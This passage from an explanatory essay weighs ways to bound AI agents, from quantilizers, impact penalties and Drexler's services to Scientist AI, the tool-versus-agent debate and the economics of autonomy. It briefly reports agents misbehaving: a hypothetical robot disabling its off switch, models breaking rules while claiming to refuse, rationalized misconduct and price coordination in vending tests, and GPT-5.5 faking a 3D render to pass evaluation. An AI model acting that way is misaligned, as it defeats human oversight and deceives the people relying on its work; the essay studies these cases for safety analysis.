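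Turning everything into pink cars also scores above 0.95, so the rule permits a modest plan but doesn't require one. The outcome depends on how the agent picks among acceptable plans. It might even build a maximizer, if that was the first acceptable plan it found. Turner and Tadepalli's results also apply to some kinds of satisficer, so settling for "good enough" doesn't necessarily remove the tendency to seek power.

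### Choosing at random from the best plans

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a way to close this loophole. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces the idea with an AI that has to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. A maximizer would cause one if that were the most profitable plan. Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, works as follows:

1. Start with a trusted distribution of plans, such as the plans that careful human traders would choose, with their probabilities.
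2. Rank the plans by expected score.
3. Keep only the best fraction, q, of the distribution.
4. Choose one of the remaining plans at random, in proportion to its original probability.

Step 3 removes some plans and makes each of the others 1/q times as likely as before. The expected cost of the quantilizer's choice is therefore at most 1/q times the expected cost of the trusted distribution:

E[cost of quantilizer] ≤ (1/q) × E[cost of trusted distribution]

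The cost can be anything that is never negative, including a kind of harm that nobody thought to measure. With q = 0.01, the agent chooses from the best 1% of plans, and no plan becomes more than 100 times as likely as it was:

| Chance of disaster in the trusted distribution | Highest possible chance with q = 0.1 | Highest possible chance with q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
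| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | No protection |

The highest values occur when every disastrous plan is in the best 1%. That could easily happen, because harmful shortcuts often score well.

The average plan chosen with q = 0.01 would be better than 99.5% of the plans in the trusted distribution. Taking 100 plans at random and keeping the best is simpler and also makes no plan more than 100 times as likely, but its average result would be better than only 99%. This fits another of Taylor's results, which *When to use quantilization* explains, that for any such limit, no method achieves a higher expected score than quantilizing.

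However, the guarantee covers only one choice at a time, so over 1,000 tasks with a 1-in-10,000 risk each, the chance of at least one disaster is about 10%. It also weakens quickly if an agent quantilizes each step instead of a whole plan. Three steps with q = 0.01 could make a sequence of actions 100³, or a million, times as likely as it would be if the agent copied the people it learned from. To keep that factor at 100 over 50 steps, the agent would have to choose from the best 91% of actions at each step, which is barely different from copying those people.

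The same 100-fold limit applies to success. If human researchers would find a cure for a disease once in a million attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would find it at most once in 10,000 attempts. Quantilizing is useful for doing a familiar job about as well as people do on their best days, but not for work far beyond what people can do.

It also depends on a distribution that people have good reason to trust. If the agent starts by treating every possible plan as equally likely, Turner and Tadepalli's results apply to it as well. A distribution based on what people have done is safer, but it is hard to get for a new kind of task.

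### Penalties for large effects

Another approach is to subtract a penalty for changing the world too much:

score = task reward − λ × impact

The developer measures impact against a baseline, such as what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. According to Arbital's *Limited AGI*, a successful penalty would remove an AI's incentive to pursue larger-scale plans. LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI alignment, describes low impact as complementary to milder optimization, since low impact limits the agent's effects and milder optimization limits how hard it tries.

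Suppose delivering coffee is worth 10 points. An ordinary trip succeeds 99% of the time and has an impact of 2. Disabling the off switch first raises success to 99.9%, but increases the impact to 5:

| Strength of penalty (λ) | Ordinary trip | Disable the switch first | Do nothing | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.88 | 9.94 | 0 | Disable the switch |
| 0.1 | 9.70 | 9.49 | 0 | Ordinary trip |
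| 6 | −2.10 | −20.01 | 0 | Do nothing |

The robot does what its owner wants if λ is between 0.03 and 4.95. The range is this wide only because the impact measure counts disabling the switch as a large effect. If the measure counted only broken objects, both plans might have an impact of zero, and the robot would disable the switch at any value of λ.

Some tasks also need a large effect. A new medicine may save many lives, and a measure that treats every change alike would penalize that benefit as much as a disaster. A developer could reduce the penalty until the agent does useful work, but might then reduce it too far. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Alex Turner, who has worked on such penalties, compared the setting to a knob and expected it to "get turned too far".

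### Services instead of one agent

The proposals so far change how an agent makes decisions, but Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford, argued that very capable AI doesn't have to be an agent with broad goals. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes Comprehensive AI Services, in which many systems each perform particular tasks. One of the services is developing new services, so the collection could become as capable as a superintelligence without any part having an open-ended goal. Agents would be one of many kinds of product these services could provide.

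Language translation is Drexler's example of a service that could become superhuman and still be safe. A translator may need to know a great deal about the world, but its task is still only to translate the text it is given. Drexler also draws on Bostrom's claim that high intelligence can go with almost any goal. Contrary to the usual conclusion, he argues that this includes bounded goals, some of which give a system no reason to seek power.

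Drexler later described how such systems could handle large projects under what he calls the open agency model. If a company wants to build a factory, for example, several models propose plans, and other models criticize and compare them to help people choose. Separate agents then carry out parts of the chosen plan, each with a budget and schedule, while others monitor the results. Most proposals are never used, so a harmful one does no damage unless it gets past both the critics and the people.

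The strength of this arrangement depends on how independent the critics are. If each of three critics misses a harmful plan 10% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, all three miss it only 0.1% of the time. If they run on the same model and have the same blind spots, as Claudius and its manager did, all three could miss it close to 10% of the time.

Drexler's framework separates roles rather than abilities, so the same very capable model can fill any or all of them. This fits current practice better than a collection of narrow programs would, since most companies build their agents on a few general-purpose models. OpenAI's use of agents for research is also partly structured this way, because people set the priorities and delegate particular tasks. However, companies may face competitive pressure to combine these roles in one faster agent. Drexler accepts that dangerous agents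 could still emerge, and that preventing them from reaching catastrophic goals may require a degree of cooperation that is hard to achieve.

### Scientist AI

In February 2025, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed building powerful AI that is not an agent. Their "Scientist AI" would explain the world without trying to change it. One part would produce theories to explain the data it receives, with a probability for each. Another would use those theories to answer questions. Both would represent uncertainty, so the system would be less likely to give a confident answer when several theories fit the data.

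Today's chatbots learn partly by imitating people and partly by producing answers people like. Bengio's group thought that both methods could lead to systems with goals such as self-preservation. Scientist AI would instead treat what people say as evidence to explain. If a company writes that its bridge is safe, the system would consider both whether the bridge is safe and why the company might have written that.

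The group also wanted Scientist AI to supervise agents. It would estimate the probability that each proposed action would cause harm, and ordinary software would block the action if the estimate was too high. The reviewing model in Claude Code already does a similar job, but it misses some dangerous actions. Scientist AI would have to do much better to make a very capable agent safe, including on actions whose harm appears only months later.

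In June 2025, Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit, to develop the idea. The original paper was a research plan and did not report a working system, so it left open whether a large model trained this way would have no goals and how well it would perform compared with ordinary models.

### When bounded parts add up to an agent

A system that only answers questions can become part of an agent with very little extra code. A developer could ask Scientist AI which action would most increase a company's profits, have a scaffold carry out that action, and then ask again. The whole system would then be pursuing an open-ended goal, even though the model would only be answering questions.

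BabyAGI combined three prompts, each a bounded request, into an open-ended agent. Drexler acknowledged in a 2019 report that the conditions for avoiding such emergent behavior need further study.

Separate agents might also cooperate in unintended ways. Drexler argues that collusion among AI systems is fragile and easy to disrupt. The simulated vending competition offers a little evidence for both sides, since the agents began to coordinate prices but one of them soon undercut the others. Those agents were competitors, and copies of one model working for the same company may have less reason to undercut each other.

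These cases weaken the claim that bounded parts are enough, but they don't make the parts useless. In an open agency, a person can read a plan before anyone carries it out, refuse to fund the next stage, or replace one of the critics. BabyAGI had none of these checks. The danger comes mainly from connecting the parts in a loop with no limit and no one watching it.

### Goals that nobody specified

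All four ways of limiting an agent's pursuit of a goal assume that developers can decide what the agent pursues. Training may not give them that much control. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys because its developers rewarded it for opening chests. Collecting keys usually helped it do this during training. In an environment with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests.

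Turner and Tadepalli likewise point out that a reward changes how a system behaves during training but doesn't guarantee that the system will try to earn reward afterwards. An agent given a bounded task in its prompt could still have learned an open-ended goal. Turner also told AXRP that impact penalties don't address this problem, which researchers call inner alignment.

Thorstad thinks the risk falls as systems become more capable and train on a wider range of situations. To illustrate this, Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It proposed sensible strategies and, when asked, refused to give every living person tumors to speed up the research. This shows that the model understood what people would want, which the key-collecting agent could not have done.

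But an answer in a conversation is weak evidence of how an agent would act over a long task. Some models in Khurdi's office tasks broke a rule while stating that they had refused to, and Claude Fable 5 rationalized its misconduct in the vending tests. Neither case comes close to an attempt to take power, and Thorstad is right that no known example of a wrongly learned goal does either. But the two cases show that a model can state or explain a rule without reliably following it.

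### Whether today's agents maximize anything

The power-seeking argument is much weaker for agents that don't consistently pursue a goal, and many current agents don't seem to. Claudius passed up an easy profit, and one agent in Vending-Bench gave up on its business. Agents' results also often vary from one run of a task to the next. A system that maximized profit, or anything else, would probably behave more consistently.

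These failures are only partly reassuring, because some came from weak planning and memory, which have since improved. Newer agents can run a simulated business for a year without losing track of the task. Developers also train agents with reinforcement learning to do better at long tasks, which may make them pursue goals more persistently. Turner and Tadepalli argue similarly that older learning algorithms were harmless partly because they could not learn the complicated actions needed to avoid shutdown.

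More capable agents won't necessarily maximize a single goal. People become more competent without giving up everything else they care about, and a language model learns from vast amounts of text about human concerns. A capable agent might grow a company and also refuse to break the law, because its training made it care about both. The safety argument then depends on how strongly the agent holds its other concerns when it could gain a lot by ignoring them, and experiments with small stakes can't settle that.

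### Generality, agency and alignment

Some writers summarize these difficulties as a three-way trade-off in which an AI system can fully achieve only two of generality, agency, and alignment with what people want. On this view, a chatbot gives up agency, a self-driving car gives up generality, and a general agent that pursues open-ended goals gives up alignment.

None of the arguments above proves this. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem is about most settings of an agent's goal, so some settings may make it both capable and safe. Human employees are also general and can act independently, yet most companies trust them to do their jobs. But companies usually limit what each employee can do alone, and no employee has the abilities of a superintelligence.

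Giving up one of the three also doesn't guarantee the other two. Thorstad mentions a simple agent whose developers rewarded it for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. The agent was misaligned even though its task was very narrow. A chatbot without tools can also cause harm if it gives dangerous advice and a person follows it.

If the trade-off were strict, agents would become less aligned as they became more general and more autonomous. The evidence is mixed. In Rabanser and colleagues' tests, newer models did more and broke fewer rules, but the tests were short customer service tasks with clear policies. The misconduct in the vending tests appeared in much longer runs, where breaking rules could increase profits. No one has measured generality, autonomy and alignment well enough to tell whether alignment is improving fast enough.

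The claim is more convincing as a statement about what developers can check. They can test a narrow agent on most of the situations it will meet, and people can read a chatbot's answer before acting on it. A general agent will meet situations its developers never tested and will often act before anyone has looked at its plan.

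## What bounding an agent costs

A bounded-task agent is easier to check than a general one, but it has to wait whenever a person must approve something, and it handles only the cases its developers foresaw. Since at least 2012, some writers have argued that these drawbacks are serious enough for limited AI to lose out to AI that acts on its own.

### Karnofsky's tool and Yudkowsky's reply

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a case for limited AI in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), a critique of the organization now called MIRI. The main example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The driver can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky called software like this a tool, and contrasted its instructions with an agent's:

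- **Tool:** calculate which action would do best on some measure, then explain that action, its likely results and the alternatives to the user.
- **Agent:** calculate which action would do best on the same measure, then carry it out.

A tool differs from an agent only in the last step, where it displays its results instead of acting on them, so a programmer who can build the agent can usually build the tool. Karnofsky saw no reason for a tool to deceive its user, since nothing in its instructions makes it maximize anything when it displays its results. A tool far more intelligent than people could still be very useful, for example in working out how to build a safe agent. But a tool is more limited than most bounded-task agents, which can at least act within their task.

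Yudkowsky answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) that the proposal sounded safer when described in English than it would look as a working design. It left four difficult parts unexplained: how the tool would understand what the user wants, predict the results of an action, find a good plan without examining every possible one, and explain that plan. An error in any of the first three could produce a harmful plan in a tool as easily as in an agent.

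The explanation is supposed to let the user catch such a plan, but it may not. A chess program's full reason for a move is a search through billions of sequences of moves, too many for a person to check. If a tool recommends a DNA sequence that will produce a cancer-curing protein, people may be unable to confirm that the protein will fold as predicted. Rewarding the tool for accurate explanations can also go wrong. In an example Yudkowsky took from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool truthfully reports that death is certain, because it predicts that the patient will respond by committing suicide, which ends the disease at no cost.

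Yudkowsky also disputed that software naturally takes the form of advice. Computers reallocate memory and cars change their fuel mix without their owners' approval. People notice the programs that request input, but most code runs without it because a person's advice wouldn't be worth getting. Yudkowsky accepted that a planning tool might be the right design, and denied only that this was obvious.

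A system administrator who commented on Karnofsky's post described how programs come to act on their own in ordinary work. The administrator first writes a program that answers a question and, once its answers are reliable, lets it act with as little human input as possible. Learning to do this without causing damage took the administrator long experience and many errors.

Current agents support part of each side's case. As Karnofsky expected, calculating an action and carrying it out are separate steps, because a model's request has no effect until the scaffold runs it. But developers have built many scaffolds that run these requests. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the companion site to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, adds that developers may not be able to choose a docile tool, because training an AI to be more effective tends to make it act more like an agent.

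### Gwern's economic argument

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, addresses the competitive disadvantage of bounding an agent. It argues separately that agents are worth more to their users than tool AIs and that they become more intelligent.

The economic claim rests on Amdahl's law, the rule from computing that speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts come to take up most of the time. Suppose software does nine hours of work on a ten-hour job and a person spends one hour reviewing it. If the software becomes 100 times faster, its share falls to about five minutes, but the job still takes an hour and five minutes. Removing the reviewer would have saved 10% of the time before the speedup but would save 92% after it, so the temptation to remove the reviewer grows as the AI improves, even if the reviewer is as useful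 as ever.

The reviewer may also become less useful. In advanced chess, where people play with help from programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, players let the program suggest moves and picked among them. By around 2007, Gwern writes, victories increasingly came from human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square.

In chess, it's unusually easy to tell when people have stopped improving a program's play, because every game has a clear result. A clinic can't learn so quickly whether its nurses improve an agent's insurance work. Gwern's other main example, high-frequency trading, shows the danger of speed as well as its value. A firm trading in microseconds can't have a person approve each order, and when Knight Capital's software went wrong, people struggled to find the problem as the losses mounted.

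An agent doesn't need a broad goal to act without human approval, though. A post on the blog Bayesian Investor points out that people could make all the strategic decisions before a trading program starts, leaving it only to react to patterns in prices. It would trade unsupervised but remain a narrow service. The same post concedes more on chess, where human-computer teams remained competitive for only about a decade.

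### Gwern's technical argument

Gwern's technical claim is that a system learns better when it can choose what to learn from and how to compute. Suppose a laboratory wants to find the lowest of 1,000 doses at which a drug works, and each test gives a reliable answer. If it has to choose all its tests in advance, it must test nearly every dose to be sure of finding the threshold. Choosing each dose after seeing the last result lets it start in the middle, rule out half the remaining doses after each test, and finish in ten tests.

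The same principle applies inside a model. It can spend more computation on the hard parts of a problem, or select the training examples it would learn most from. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, first learned to predict the moves in human games. It then played against itself, reached positions that never appeared in those games, and improved from professional to superhuman strength. Gwern adds that a system trained only on experts' records may be dangerous outside routine use, because experts avoid the worst mistakes and the records therefore contain no examples of them.

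Gwern also gives a short proof that an agent can do at least as well as any tool, since it can always choose to only give advice. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and it concerns the best an agent could do, which actual agents may fall short of. In Khurdi's office tasks, some of the models changed a record they could have left alone, a mistake that a tool without permission to change records can't make.

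Most of Gwern's examples are choices about computation, training or data. A developer can let an agent make all of these choices without letting it spend money or email customers. AlphaGo, for example, needed access only to a simulated board. The argument for wider permissions is stronger when an agent can get information only by acting in the world, as in a laboratory experiment, but even then it can work on a defined question within a budget. Gwern acknowledges that these more flexible systems are harder to build and can need far more computation to train, and calls reinforcement learning "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch".

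The technical argument is therefore good evidence against fixing every step in advance, but much weaker evidence for giving agents open-ended goals. The economic argument applies more broadly, because it gives companies a reason to loosen whichever limit is slowing them down.

### The owner who can't specify every step

Delegation raises a separate problem from speed because the person in charge runs out of attention. Bayesian Investor illustrates this with an imaginary pizza company. At first, the owner makes every decision and the cooks follow a recipe exactly. This can continue until the company has a few hundred employees, when supervising them takes most of the owner's time. With thousands of employees, the owner has to let others decide whom to hire and how to balance taste against health.

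If each employee's work raises three decisions a week for the owner, and each decision takes five minutes, an owner who works 50 hours a week can handle 200 employees. With 5,000 employees, the decisions would take 1,250 hours a week. The same limit applies to someone who directs many AI agents, and faster agents reach it sooner because they raise more decisions per hour.

A broad instruction also covers situations nobody foresaw. A recipe that specifies one brand of cheese doesn't help when the supplier closes, but a cook who knows the pizza should be tasty and reasonably healthy can choose another brand. The cook has to interpret the instruction, though, and may do so differently from the owner.

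Even after delegating, the imaginary owner would restrict spending on long-term development to a few percent of the company's resources. But an owner who wants a still larger business has to stop managing and invest in many companies instead, rewarding them mostly for profit and barely tracking what each spends on research. Bayesian Investor expects the burden of supervision to tempt people to give AI broader goals in the same way, though probably after the kind of narrow services Drexler described have reached human level.

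The comparison with a company is useful but makes agents look better than they are. Employees answer to the law and can lose their jobs. They also rarely all misunderstand an instruction in the same way, but a thousand agents running on one model might. The post also notes that corporations and governments have often done more harm than we would expect of mere tools, even though people run them.

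### The cost of building and maintaining narrow agents

A workflow sends every case it doesn't recognize to a person. If a shop receives 1,000 emails a day and its workflows cover 85% of them, staff must handle the other 150. At six minutes each, that takes 15 hours. The developer can write more branches, but each new branch covers a rarer problem than the last. A free-running agent that correctly resolved half of those emails would save more than seven hours of work a day, provided it passed the rest to staff instead of guessing. The mismatch between the customer's spelling of "Vortex Labs" and the shop's database is a typical case, which was easy to resolve once an agent was free to search differently.

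Dividing work among many narrow agents adds upkeep. Each has its own prompt, tools and tests, and when a shop changes its returns policy, someone has to find and update every agent that depends on it. One customer email might also need several agents, if it asks for a refund, a new delivery address and news of a second order. If three hand-offs between agents each preserve all the important details 97% of the time, the details survive all three only 91% of the time. A general agent can avoid these hand-offs by keeping the whole conversation in one context, as long as it fits.

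Fixed steps can also limit the gain from a stronger model. If a new model raises the shop's accuracy on covered emails from 95% to 99%, the share of all emails resolved rises only from 81% to 84%, because the 15% that aren't covered never reach the model. A newer model may not need the structure that an earlier one did. Earlier Claude models needed a complex set of helper programs to play the video game Pokémon, while Claude Fable 5 finished it using only screenshots.

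Comparisons between fixed and free designs go out of date as models change. Fixed steps did better in two earlier cases, STeP's website procedures in 2024 and the million-move Towers of Hanoi in 2025. In both, the developers knew the right steps in advance, and the models are now old. STeP also differed from the agent it beat in ways other than its fixed procedures. Anthropic's 2026 advice to try a single agent first reflects newer models, but a fair test would give both designs the same current model and budget.

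### What a general agent has to learn

A theorem from Google DeepMind helps explain why general ability is hard to get from a system that considers only its next step. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent good at a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned a model of its environment, meaning an estimate of the probability of each result after each action.

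The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can observe its state in full.
- The agent can get from any state to any other, has at least two actions, and faces rules that don't change.
- The agent can take on any goal that consists of up to n sub-goals in sequence, or a choice between such sequences.
- On each of these goals, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate.

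The proof recovers the world model from the agent's choices. Suppose a button opens a door 70% of the time. The agent's first action must commit it to one of two goals, either that the door will open at most k times in 100 presses or that it will open more than k times. A competent agent chooses the second goal when k is 20 and the first when k is 90. The value of k at which it switches shows roughly how often the button works, even if nobody can see inside the agent.

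If P is the true probability of a result, the error in the recovered estimate is at most:

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For a result with a true probability of 50%, the formula gives these limits, in percentage points:

| Sub-goals in sequence (n) | Failure rate 10% | Failure rate 50% | Failure rate 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 24 | 32 | 71 |
| 101 | 7.5 | 10 | 22 |
| 1,001 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 7.1 |

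An agent's world model has to become more accurate as its goals get longer. Even an agent that reaches only 10% of the best possible success rate must have a fairly accurate world model if it does so on every kind of goal with 1,001 sub-goals.

The theorem does not apply to agents limited to immediate goals. Richens and colleagues prove separately that nobody can usefully narrow down any of the probabilities from the choices of an agent that cares only about the result of its next action. Such an agent has to know which button is more likely to open the door, but it can choose perfectly without knowing whether that button works 90% of the time or 9%. The actual probabilities matter over a sequence of goals, because the agent has to compare long routes.

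They also tested a simplified version of the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's assumption. The method still recovered the environment's probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

The theorem shows that a developer can't build an agent with wide-ranging, long-term competence unless the agent also learns a world model. An agent that handles only insurance requests can do its job without one, but will probably fail when the job changes. The theorem doesn't show that only agents can have such a model. A system such as Scientist AI could in principle learn the same model and use it only to answer questions. Richens and colleagues also think that people could use a model extracted from an agent to check whether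 its plans are safe. The proof covers only environments that the agent can fully observe, which excludes most workplaces.

### General agents on freelance projects

Evidence of what general agents can do on paid work has changed quickly. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) includes 240 projects that people, mostly Upwork freelancers, had already completed. The projects cover 23 categories of work, including architecture, product design, video, audio and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, while the averages were 28.9 hours and $633.

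An agent receives the client's brief and files and must produce the finished work. Human evaluators compare it with the professional's version and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. They agreed with one another more than 94% of the time. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. At launch, the best agent's rate was 2.5%.

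| Date | Model | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best agent at launch | 2.5% |
| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The mid-2026 results come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the November ones from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. With about 240 projects, sampling error could move the top score by around six percentage points, so the rise is far too large to be chance. Better models don't account for all of it, because by mid-2026 the Center for AI Safety was giving each agent a full desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticized the work until it approved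 the result or the money ran out.

One general agent attempted all these kinds of work, each of which would otherwise have required its own workflow. Success did not fall as projects got longer. The agents could not do some jobs that a professional can do quickly, such as transcribing music, but they finished some digital art and coding in minutes that would take a person hours. Time horizons measured on software tasks are therefore a poor guide to how agents perform on this mixture of work.

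The failures take a lot of work to find. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom that was supposed to show a 3D model. The model was crude, and GPT-5.5 had made the picture with an image generator. The Center for AI Safety tested an automated judge, which scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, nearly three times the human evaluators' figure. Discovering the fake required opening the 3D file, which the judge could not do reliably.

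Results are less favorable when models are tested on an organization's own work. In October 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements, so someone would still have to find and fix the rest. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) later tested six models, including newer ones from the same two companies, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

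General agents have done better on some long research tasks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the model formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Mathematicians have had a proof since the 1990s, but formalizing it means rewriting every step so that a computer can check it. A developer could not have written a workflow for this without first doing much of the formalization.

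The theorem and the freelance projects were bounded tasks, each with a defined result and a way to judge it, in which the agent was free to choose its steps. These achievements are strong evidence for giving agents that freedom, but they provide little evidence about agents that set their own goals.

### When more autonomy pays

A company deciding whether to loosen an agent's limits can compare what it gains with what it risks. More autonomy pays when:

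extra tasks completed × value of each > extra harmful failures × loss from each + extra cost of running and checking

Suppose each completed task is worth $100 to a company. A bounded agent completes 60% of these tasks and causes harm on 1%. A more autonomous agent completes 80%, causes harm on 5%, and costs $5 more per task to run and check. The company can also pay a person $10 per task to review the agent's action before it takes effect, which prevents 90% of the harm.

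In the reversible version of the task, the agent edits code and a harmful mistake costs $50, because an engineer has to restore the old version. In the irreversible version, it sends payments, and a harmful mistake costs $5,000. The average value of each task to the company is then:

| Arrangement | Reversible mistake ($50) | Irreversible mistake ($5,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded agent, no review | $59.50 | $10 |
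| More autonomous agent, no review | $72.50 | −$175 |
| Bounded agent, reviewed | $49.95 | $45 |
| More autonomous agent, reviewed | $64.75 | $40 |

When mistakes are reversible, the company should choose the more autonomous agent and skip the review. When they are irreversible, that agent loses $175 per task without review, although it completes more work. Without review, the two agents break even when a harmful mistake costs $375.

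If each mistake costs $5,000, the more autonomous agent would be the better choice without review only if it caused harm on no more than 1.3% of tasks. A trial of 100 tasks couldn't reliably distinguish that rate from the bounded agent's 1%. With review, the choice is close and depends on how many harmful actions the reviewers catch. If they caught 95% instead of 90%, the more autonomous agent would come out ahead, at $52.50 to $47.50. If they caught only 13.6%, as testers did in Anthropic's study of permission requests, it would lose $151 per task.

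For some work, no workflow exists, so the alternative to a general agent is to pay a person. At an automation rate of 41.3%, trying an agent first on a $200 freelance project saves an average of $82.60 in freelancer fees, if the agent's chance of success doesn't depend on the project's price and the client rejects all bad work. The attempt is worthwhile only if computing and checking cost less than that in total. At the 2.5% rate of October 2025, the limit was $5. At Claude Fable 5's 15.8%, it was $31.60. The Center for AI Safety allowed that model to spend up to $150 per project, so a success in its test didn't necessarily mean a saving.

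These calculations treat failures as independent and put a price on each one, so they work badly for a fault that affects thousands of copies of an agent at once, or for harm so large that no company could pay for it. They also assume that the company bears the whole loss. If it bears only $300 of each $5,000 mistake and its customers bear the rest, the company gains $3 per task by switching to the more autonomous agent without review, but the company and its customers together lose $185 per task. Competition can therefore favor autonomy even when it causes a net loss overall.
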